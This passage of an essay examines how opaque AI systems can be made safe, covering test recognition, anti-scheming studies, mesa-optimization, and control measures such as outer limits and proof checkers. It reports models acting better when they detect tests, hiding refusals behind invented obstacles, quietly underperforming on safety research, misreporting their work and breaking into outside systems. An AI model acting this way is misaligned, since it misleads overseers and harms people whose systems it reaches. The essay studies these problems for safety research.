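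The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. This creates a new problem for testing, because the version that finishes a task may not have existed when people tested the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that manages the archive and picks the parents, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a newer system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for making modifications. If it edits that procedure many times, people may still be able to read the current version, but they can no longer explain the results by pointing to a procedure they chose.

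### Selection that nobody set up

AI systems may also evolve without anyone running a search. Natural selection requires only that systems differ, that copies resemble the originals and that some are copied more than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will tend to spread AI systems that are good at gaining influence and resources, even at people's expense.

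Suppose many companies use AI assistants to handle subscription cancellations, and 1 percent of the assistants happen to make cancelling slightly harder. Those assistants keep more customers, so other companies copy their instructions, and the ratio of these assistants to the rest, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by 20 percent each month. After two years, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.2<sup>24</sup>, or about 79, and nearly 45 percent of the assistants make cancelling harder. Each company chose which assistant to copy, but perhaps none noticed why it kept more customers.

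This process is harder to study than evolutionary searches in a laboratory. Thompson wrote down his fitness function and could examine the circuit's ancestors, but nobody wrote a fitness function for the assistants, and each company may have kept only the latest version of its assistant. An investigator would have to work out both how an assistant behaves and what it was selected for.

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in *PNAS*. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is clearly a breeder scenario. According to the blog post *Evolving AI* (2026), the researchers worry about ecosystem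 scenarios because selection for copying leads to cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. The post adds that any safeguard would favour systems that happen to get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Something similar happened when Ofria tried to stop his programs from copying themselves faster.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that people still control the copying. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that developers who set the benchmarks and decide which versions survive are domesticating AI systems, as farmers domesticated animals. *The Selfish Machine*, a response to Hendrycks, accepts that superintelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. The disagreement is mainly about how close we are to that situation.

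Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that experimenters have already seen AI systems copy themselves without being explicitly told to, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this behavior did not result from evolution. These observations show that unsupervised copying, one of the conditions for an ecosystem, is possible, but not that AI systems are already evolving outside human control.

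Müller and colleagues' other answer, which is more relevant to opacity, is that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, if a system does something catastrophic once in every million uses, 10,000 realistic tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If a million people then use the system every day, we should expect about one catastrophe a day. Müller and colleagues go too far in calling this kind of evaluation inevitable, since researchers could read the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and can sometimes trace what happens inside a network. But behaviour is still the main evidence for most of what a large network does.

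Boudry's objection is therefore a stronger argument about control than about understanding. Farmers could decide which animals to breed without knowing anything about genes, and they could stop breeding a dangerous line. But control over copying doesn't guarantee the intended result. Breeders of flat-faced dogs chose the parents and still produced many dogs that struggle to breathe.

The line between breeding and an ecosystem may also be hard to draw. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing not only the model but also the whole system around it for its capacity to evolve. For example, a company's agents might rewrite their own instructions overnight and copy the most successful version to one another. People chose the benchmark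 that defines success, but if nobody reads the new instructions before they spread, the company has kept only part of a breeder's control.

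## Whether a system that is not understood is therefore unsafe

A system can work well for years without anyone understanding it. The argument that a system is dangerous because nobody understands it depends on several further claims, and its critics disagree about which of them is wrong.

### The argument in four premises

Grace and colleagues assert that systems nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects, but they don't say why. With a reason added, the argument has four premises:

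1. The makers of a system do not know the mechanism that produces its behaviour.
2. Without that knowledge, they can forecast its behaviour less well in conditions they have not tested.
3. People will use the system in such conditions.
4. If the system is powerful, a mistake there can do great harm.

If all four are true, a powerful system is more dangerous when nobody understands it than if somebody did. The argument doesn't establish how dangerous that is. If a lack of understanding tripled the chance of a disaster, a chance of one in a billion would rise to three in a billion, which hardly anyone need worry about, but a chance of one in fifty would rise to about one in seventeen. Grace and colleagues list this uncertainty about the size of the risk as a key counterargument to their own case.

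The makers of a system may know the mechanism relevant to one question but not to another. For most questions about leading language models, they don't know it. But engineers can read FunSearch's packing rule, and Thompson and Layzell answered one question about their chip's reliability without fully explaining the chip. The argument that a system is unsafe because it is not understood therefore has to be made separately for each question that matters to safety.

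Grace and colleagues also rely on the claim that people have mostly understood the technology they built, but they doubt it because drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody could explain how it relieves pain until 1971. The four premises don't depend on this claim about history, but aspirin raises the harder question of how much an explanation adds to a good set of tests.

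### How much a mechanism helps

Suppose a manufacturer tests two refrigerator controllers in rooms between 10 and 30°C, and both keep the food cold. The first runs the compressor whenever the inside is warmer than 5°C, a rule that an engineer can read. The second is a trained network that also receives the room temperature. The engineer knows what the first controller will do in a 40°C room because its rule doesn't use the room temperature. The network may have learned the same rule, or one that works only between 10 and 30°C, and she can't tell which from the tests.

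A convincing explanation can still lead to a bad forecast. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When a large American trial compared the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on the placebo, and the researchers stopped giving those two in 1989. Doctors have good reason to trust a well-run trial over a plausible mechanism.

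Readable software has failed badly too. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4 and was still running a calculation that had no use after lift-off. This calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected because the number could never get that large on an Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the limit. Both guidance computers shut down, and the rocket swerved off course.

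The engineers had understood the software and reasoned correctly about the old rocket, but nobody repeated the reasoning for the new one. An inquiry board explained the failure in less than seven weeks, which would have been much harder with a trained network. Knowing a mechanism usually improves forecasts, but only if the explanation is right and somebody applies it to the new conditions. Readable code loses most of this advantage if nobody reads it, as was the case with much of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied.

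### Drugs, dogs and colleagues

The comparison with drugs is a better objection to the claim that people will use a system in untested conditions. A good trial gives the drug to the same kinds of people who will later take it, in the same doses. Human bodies change very slowly, so a trial from 1990 is still informative today. Drugs used outside the tested conditions can be as dangerous as the argument implies. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, injured more than 10,000 children before birth because its makers had not properly tested it in pregnancy.

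People constantly use general-purpose language models outside the conditions they were tested in, connecting them to new tools and asking for things their makers never thought of. A hospital that uses a small network only to measure bones in X-rays is in a position much more like that of a doctor prescribing a drug, so the comparison works fairly well there.

A drug also doesn't respond to being in a trial, whereas a language model might respond to being tested. Patients often feel better if they believe they are getting a treatment, so researchers don't tell them whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. To take a similar precaution with a language model, researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

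Dogs sometimes fail this kind of test. A dog that never touches the dinner while the family is watching may steal it from an empty kitchen. Owners still manage their dogs without knowing any neuroscience, partly because people have been breeding dogs for thousands of years. *The Selfish Machine* points out that breeders can select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression, and argues that AI developers could do the same. But it also attributes human dominance over other species to intelligence, not strength. We can trust dogs partly because we can outwit them, so our success with them is weak evidence that we could trust AI systems that might be smarter than us.

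People can't explain how their colleagues' brains work, but they rely on them because they are familiar with how people behave. An accurate emulation would be familiar in the same way. But employers don't rely on familiarity alone when the stakes are high. A company may trust its accountant completely and still require a second signature on large payments.

### Models that recognise a test

If testing is good enough for drugs, it might be good enough for AI. It is enough for a network that controls a lift's doors, because the company can try every possible input. Testers can try only a sample of the inputs to a larger system, which leaves some statistical uncertainty. More tests would reduce that uncertainty, but they don't help if the system behaves differently when it is being tested.

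According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a tester in 2024 hid an out-of-place sentence in a long text for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to find. The model found it and wrote that somebody might have put it there "to test if I was paying attention". Researchers now use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model's text or internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

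Models can be quite good at telling tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best result was 0.83. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools, the figure was 0.95.

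We can't tell how often this happens just by reading what models write. Models that answer without written reasoning mention being in a test less than 1 percent of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore searched the internal activity of six models for a weighted sum that separates test prompts from real ones, and found one in every model, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt. The difference might be partly stylistic, and the score alone doesn't show that it affects what the models do.

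Tests can underestimate how often a model fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 4 percent of the tasks it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. It recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests. Testers will then see the fault in 0.4 percent of tests, while users will see it in 3.6 percent of real tasks. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 0.4 percent more precisely but would not reveal the higher rate in real use.

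Some evidence suggests that real models behave somewhat like this. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that a model takes fewer covert actions when it is aware of being tested. They couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

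The problem has grown since then. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Misbehaviour in a test may not be evidence of misalignment either, because the model might take the test for a harmless game. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of another leading model for similar reasons.

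OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, a statement the company added within a week of the model's release. The card also distinguishes a model that only reasons about how people will grade it from one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Only the second makes a test misleading, but a tester who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell them apart.

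A little knowledge of how a system works can help in testing it. Anthropic's researchers exposed misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing its recognition of tests, although they understood little else about the model. This is probably the best answer to the claim that testing can replace understanding, since the test needed some understanding to work.

### A model that failed its tests

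In September 2026, behavioural tests found a serious problem before a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

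OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company could decide this without knowing what caused the problem. It planned to look for the root cause afterwards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

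This success for testing shows that evaluation awareness doesn't make tests useless. Bad results are generally easier to trust than good ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its faults are likely to be at least as common in use as in testing. A good result from the same model could mean either that it lacks the fault being tested for or that it recognised the test.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Similar results are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model recognises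 more of the tests. The blogger also suspects that the model held back in some tests of biological knowledge. That could explain why outside evaluators got conflicting results, but so could differences between their tests.

### How much harm a mistake can do

An opaque program that only plays chess can't do much damage, however well it plays. The harm a mistake can do depends on what the system can access as well as how capable it is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave hundreds of agents a cybersecurity test, and they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites more than 50 times.

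Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Mint. The harm occurred during training and testing, although companies usually assume that testing happens before people can get hurt. A company that relies on tests because it can't explain a model may therefore have to protect other people from the tests.

These incidents support the claim that a capable system's mistakes can spread far beyond its users. They were far from catastrophic, and people who accept the rest of the argument disagree about how much worse things could get. CBS News reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, thinks AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, calls such warnings "doomsday narratives". The four premises can't settle this disagreement because they don't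 cover how capable future systems will be or what people will let them control.

Developers can make a system safer without understanding it any better. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This reduced the harm a mistake could do, though the models were still as hard to understand as before.

### What the score rewards and what the product pursues

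The argument so far does not depend on a system having aims. A separate argument starts from the observation that the score used to select a system does not determine what the system will pursue.

The standard example is natural selection. It favours genes that leave more copies in later generations, and for most of human history a desire for sex reliably had this effect because sex often led to children. With contraception, many people now enjoy sex and choose to have one child or none. They understand how reproduction works, but few of them mind leaving fewer copies of their genes.

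Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the decision not to have children as a possible example of what could happen in machine learning. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally for options that score highly on some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective may differ from the one that people used to train it. They describe the relationship like this:

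θ* = arg max<sub>θ</sub> E(O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)), where π<sub>θ</sub> = arg max<sub>π</sub> E(O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ))

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and π for its behaviour. The first part means that training picks the numbers whose behaviour scores best, on average, on the training objective, O<sub>base</sub>. The second part is the assumption that the network behaves in whatever way best serves its own objective, O<sub>mesa</sub>. Training scores O<sub>mesa</sub> only through the behaviour it produces, so internal objectives that lead to equally good behaviour in training score equally well.

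In one of their examples, a program learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will get the same score. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first will go to the door and the second to the chair. The second program can still find its way through a maze, but it uses that ability to reach the wrong thing.

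This differs from the problem with Lehman's mess-making robot, which had a bad scoring rule. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose scoring rule is fine but whose own objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well in training but later discovers that it can scatter the dust it has collected and sweep again. The two robots behave in much the same way, but rewriting the scoring rule would not necessarily change the second robot's objective.

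OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra fits the first kind of fault better. In late August 2026, people began to complain that the model was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research, according to Inc. Russia. It completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in safety tasks and 16 percent in tasks that measured basic capabilities. When it judged a request unsafe, it sometimes invented obstacles or silently left work undone instead of refusing openly, as it should have. OpenAI found that one of its automatic graders had scored hidden refusals higher than open ones, and found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research to deceive people. The faulty scoring may be enough to explain the model's behavior without any hidden aim.

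Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training might favour the wrong objective, even when the right one is available, because substitutes are often easier to pursue. For example, a child who dislikes pain avoids the table leg without any calculation, while one who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

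Opacity makes this kind of fault harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a network is one. They also say researchers understand very poorly what leads training to produce optimizers. Testers can catch the program that looks for red things instead of doors if they think of painting a door blue, but with an opaque system they have to guess which substitute to test for.

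### Does evolution tell us anything about training?

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution shouldn't count as evidence at all. The essay is mainly about a predicted jump in AI capabilities that would outpace safety methods, but it also covers the gap between genetic fitness and human values.

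Pope's main point is that evolution shapes a brain's behaviour only indirectly, by setting its starting structure and its sources of reward, and the brain then learns for itself. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one small adjustment to the population. Nothing corrects a person who learns to value things that don't help to spread genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, repeatedly changes the numbers that produce a network's behaviour.

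He also objects that modern people who grew up with contraception learned their values in a world that already had it. In machine-learning terms, they are a new training run, not an old system moved to new conditions. Their behaviour therefore can't show how a system trained in one environment will act in another.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because it discards a case whenever we can explain its mechanism and that mechanism doesn't directly apply to AI. The reply is right that a comparison can still have value despite a known difference. But the differences Pope points to concern the step that the analogy is about, so they seem good reasons not to use human history to estimate how often trained networks will end up with the wrong aims, or how wrong those aims will be.

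Pope's objection doesn't apply to the red-door example, because its program learns in one environment and then acts in another. He reasonably expects training to make a network act similarly in similar circumstances, but a red chair resembles a red door in one way and a blue door resembles it in another, and training doesn't determine which resemblance counts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues reported a real case from a simple video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained program often ran past it to the end. This is much better evidence than the contraception example, though we can learn little from a game-playing program with one simple habit about how common the problem is in large language models.

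Pope's objection could also weaken if AI developers start to build systems the way evolution built brains. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered by machine has a similar two-level structure, since one process shaped the rule and the rule then trained other programs. But that rule still uses the score at every step, whereas a brain receives no signal for how many copies of its genes will survive.

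### Aims that come from a person

A whole-brain emulation would get its aims from the person copied, not from a training score. An accurate copy of an accountant would start out wanting whatever she wanted when technicians preserved her brain. Natural selection never made her care about her genes, but her character already reflects this, and her friends know her character. The makers can also ask her what she wants before they copy her, although she may not know or may not tell them.

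Her aims may still differ from theirs. She might have agreed to the scan out of curiosity and not want to check invoices for the next hundred years. This would be an ordinary disagreement between employer and employee, except that she might be unable to leave.

Her aims could also change. Pope describes people as learning from rewards throughout their lives, and an emulation with working learning rules would do the same. The accountant's character would then depend partly on the signals her makers supply. If they leave out hunger, touch and most of her friends, and give her a small burst of pleasure for every invoice she finishes, she may gradually come to care more about invoices, or to care about the pleasure and not the invoices.

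If the company made slightly altered copies of her and kept whichever processed the most invoices, it would be running an evolutionary search with people as the candidates. It would again be unable to infer the winning copy's aims from its score, which would be the same whether the copy loved the work, was terrified of deletion, or approved invoices without reading them.

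## What safety work can do with a system nobody designed

A score can't show what an emulated accountant cares about, and it shows little about how other opaque systems work inside. The makers of all these systems have other ways to learn about them or make them safer. Some of these methods work only before or during the automatic process, so the table lists them in the order a team could use them.

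| Measure | Whole-brain emulation | Evolved system | Trained network | AI-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a readable form | Impossible, because the brain sets the form | Often practical | Practical for simple problems | Usual |
| Reward simplicity | Would damage the copy | Works if somebody can measure it | Gives smaller networks, not always clearer ones | Reviewers can insist on it |
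| Vary the scoring conditions | Helps only in fitting unmeasured numbers | Very useful | Very useful | Useful, through varied tests |
| Keep every version | Covers only the time after the scan | Cheap | Affordable, but changes are hard to read | Cheap, and changes are readable |
| Test the product | Slow, and may wrong the copy | Cheap in software | Cheap, but the system may recognise tests | Cheap, and the code suggests what to test |
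| Answer one narrow question | Possible with full access | Has worked even on a strange chip | Sometimes works | Usually easiest |
| Extract a readable program | Perhaps for small circuits | Possible for some networks | Has worked on tiny networks | Rarely necessary |

People can also put a simple, checked system around an opaque one. How well this works depends more on the task than on how the opaque system was made.

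### Before the process starts

Zhou and colleagues describe a growing consensus among researchers on explainable AI that people should build a readable model where they can, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. The explanation is often a second model that only approximates the first. Suppose a bank explains its network's decisions with a short list of rules that matches the network on 97 percent of applications. If the bank gets 200,000 applications a year, the rules give a different answer from the network on about 6,000 of them. A refused applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. If the bank had used the rules to make the decisions, the explanation would match every decision.

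Rewarding simplicity requires a good way to measure it. Penalizing connections made evolved networks more modular, but penalizing the wrong thing can make a system harder to understand. A search that penalizes every character would prefer `p*1.2+f` to `price * 1.2 + delivery_fee`, although only the second makes clear what the program calculates. In a brain emulation, penalizing synapses would remove whatever the tests didn't use, such as the memory of a second language.

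The makers also choose the conditions in which they score candidates. According to Lehman, researchers in evolutionary robotics don't always test a robot in situations other than those it evolved in. The simulated rooms usually contain only walls and whatever the task requires. A cleaning robot evolved in a room without vases has never lost points for breaking one. Its makers could add vases to the room, but only if they thought to do so.

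*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests an inexpensive stand-in for moving a system from simulation to the real world. Researchers would train a robot in a crude simulator, then test it in a more accurate one, or in the same one with some physical constants changed. If a walking robot falls over when the floor is 10 percent more slippery, its makers find out without damaging a real robot. They still don't know how it will cope with a real floor, which differs from the simulated ones in ways nobody has listed.

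Scoring candidates in the real world would solve that problem, but unsafe candidates could then do real damage. Lehman points out that a small change to a safe controller can produce an unsafe one, and that a robot that learns from penalties has to break a vase before it is penalized for breaking vases. He thinks people may therefore have to be involved, to supply the knowledge of what is dangerous.

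### While the process runs

Keeping every version of a small system takes little storage. A record of every circuit in Thompson's search, for example, would take up about 56 megabytes. A network with 200 billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so a thousand saved versions would need 400 terabytes. A company that can afford to train such a network can also afford that much storage.

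A record of how a system developed is most useful when people can read the changes. Researchers used the stored code of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents to trace a false perfect score directly to the change that caused it. Saved versions of a network can show when an ability formed, but comparing two of them gives billions of slightly different numbers. The most important part of a brain emulation's history took place in a living person before the scan, and nobody recorded it.

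Researchers can also restart the process from a saved version. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, then splitting it into several runs with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. If the runs produce similar results, researchers can predict more from how they set up the search. If the results differ greatly, a good result from one run is little reason to expect a good result from another.

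Ecoffet and colleagues are mainly concerned with *open-ended search*, which keeps producing new things without aiming at a fixed target, as Picbreeder did. In ordinary training, people at least try to design a score that reflects what they want. In open-ended search, they reward something like survival or novelty and hope that useful systems emerge, and those systems may then learn to pursue something other than what was rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

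They don't think more control is always an improvement. They attribute much of what people value, including justice and creativity, to the human ability to pursue things other than reproduction. A method that had kept our ancestors strictly to reproduction might have prevented all of this. But the same freedom would be alarming in a powerful AI system whose new aims nobody had approved.

The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did serious ecological damage without affecting the pest they were meant to control. The breeders selected for one visible trait and decided which foxes would mate, whereas nobody had that kind of control over the toads. This suggests that control over reproduction matters a lot, though two cases aren't enough to show how far people could steer an open-ended search in a computer. Ecoffet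 and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, and Lehman doubts that safety plans written for ordinary machine learning would apply to such systems.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its uses. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

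(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3 percent. If people then use the system a million times, the trials don't rule out about 3,000 failures. That many failures aren't necessarily likely, and there may be none.

Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If a person needs five minutes to judge each trial, that is 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 140 people. If each trial also takes five minutes of an emulation's own time, its copies will live through more than 28 years of tests in total.

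The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester who writes 50 questions and rephrases each one 20 times has 1,000 trials, but if the answers depend only on the underlying question, only 50 of them are independent, and the bound is about 6 percent. Repeating an identical test adds no information if the software always gives the same answer to it. The same calculation applies to Ecoffet and colleagues' split runs. If ten runs from the same starting point all produce a harmless robot, the exact bound on the chance that the next run produces a harmful one is still 26 percent.

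The bound holds only if the trials resemble the uses that people care about and the system stays the same. A company that retrains its model every week has to restart its count of trials each time, unless it has some other reason to think the change was harmless. An agent that rewrites its own tools while it works may never again be the system that people tested. An emulation that keeps learning will gradually come to differ from the one that passed. If a model can recognise tests, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

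Passing the cases used for scoring is even weaker evidence, because the search kept the system for passing them. The formula with the long product passed all five of its tests but got the next number wrong.

Readable code helps testers choose their trials. Someone who sees that a program stores a number in a format with a maximum of 32,767 will want to try 32,768. Finding that failure through random trials might take a very long time, and so might finding one in an equally fragile network that testers can't read.

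### Looking for failures on purpose

Evolutionary search can also help test systems. It tends to find many different solutions to a problem, so Lehman suggests using it to find many different ways to make a system fail. He cites one search that produced varied images that reliably fooled a trained network, and another that probed the hidden behaviour of a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks.

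A search that rewards near misses can find failures far more quickly than random testing. Suppose a delivery robot crashes only if the floor is wet, a door is half open and its battery is nearly flat. If each condition occurs independently on one trip in a hundred, the robot crashes once in a million trips. The search might first find that the robot skids on wet floors, then that it skids further beside a half-open door, and finally that it crashes when its battery is also nearly flat. Each step takes roughly a hundred attempts, so the search finds the crash in about 300.

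The shortcut works only when near misses can guide the search. If nothing unusual happens until all three conditions coincide, the search will do little better than chance. A search that finds no failures also doesn't give a bound like 3/n, because it picks difficult scenarios rather than typical ones. Testers therefore have good reason to run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

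### Answering one question at a time

A team can look inside a system to answer one question. Thompson and Layzell did this when they asked whether their circuit might suddenly misbehave after a long time, and interpretability researchers have done it with language models. This works best when the answer depends on a few facts that people can check. To find out whether a program can delete a customer's files, a programmer can look for the commands that delete files and work out what would trigger each one. In a trained network or an emulation, she first has to find out what such a command would look like.

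Ecoffet and colleagues worried that a search might produce entirely new kinds of network. Many interpretability methods need a lot of manual work and fit particular kinds of network, so researchers might have to start again with each new kind. Neuroscientists have had only one broad family of brains to explain and are still far from finished. Automatic interpretability would help, but researchers would need to define a good explanation precisely enough for a computer to score it. Ecoffet and colleagues think the problem is too ill-defined for that to be easy.

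### Turning a network into a program

Scoring is much easier if the aim is to reproduce a network's behaviour in short, readable code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a fully automatic system that produces such code for small networks.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly. The networks are *recurrent*: they read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward from step to step. MIPS then simplifies the network without changing what it does, and looks for whole numbers or bits hidden in the values it carries forward. For example, if one of these values is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the network is probably storing a whole number, because the values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once MIPS has decoded the values, it can make a table of how each step changes them, search for the shortest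 formulas that fit the table, and put the formulas into a Python program.

One network learned to add binary numbers. The values it kept from one step to the next formed four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program adds the way children learn to, one column at a time from the right. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), it adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100, or 4.

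Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for checking proofs about programs, to prove, with human guidance, that this program correctly adds any two binary numbers, which no amount of testing could have established. But the proof applies only to the program, so the network might still make a mistake on an untested input. To get the full benefit of the proof, people have to run the program instead of the network.

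MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach would do better today.

The success rate also overstates how well MIPS works, because Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The tasks were very simple, and MIPS still failed on some that a beginner could program, such as finding the largest number so far. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and MIPS couldn't find the pattern, though a person often could. In others, the network used continuously varying quantities where MIPS expected whole numbers. A brain emulation would probably use continuous quantities throughout, as Thompson's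 chip did with its voltages.

Even a correctly extracted program can be hard to read. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without most of the simplification, MIPS produced a correct program whose variables started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. Few readers would guess its purpose. With the full simplification, the program stored five numbers and added them. Extraction therefore needs some of the same pressure towards simplicity as evolutionary search.

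### A simple system around a complicated one

People can sometimes limit what an opaque system does without being able to explain it. For example, a trained network might control an insulin pump through a separate program of a few lines, which passes on each dose the network requests, up to 2 units an hour and 20 units a day. Engineers can prove that this program never exceeds those limits, so the limits hold whatever the network does, as long as the pump itself works.

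The program still lets the network give 2 units to a patient who needs none, or none to a patient who needs 2. To prevent those mistakes, it would have to calculate how much insulin the patient needs, which is the difficult problem the network was supposed to solve. A simple outer system is therefore most useful when dangerous outputs are much easier to recognise than good ones. That is often true of motors, valves and payments, but rarely of medical advice or a long piece of software.

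Lehman mentions a related idea, in which a controller known to be safe takes over when a system meets unfamiliar circumstances. A delivery robot could stop and call for help. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its safe controller must be able to fly the plane. The robot also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar circumstances, and another trained network may not be reliable enough.

### Proof in place of testing

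Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*. They propose letting AI systems discover useful methods but running only ordinary programs that come with a proof of safety. People, with AI help, would write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. An AI system would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A simple checker, which AI could not write, would test every step of the proof. Powerful hardware would run only programs that passed.

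The proposal relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a pencil can quickly check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. One checker for mathematical proofs is about 300 lines of Python. People could understand the checker completely and would not have to trust or understand the AI system that wrote the proof.

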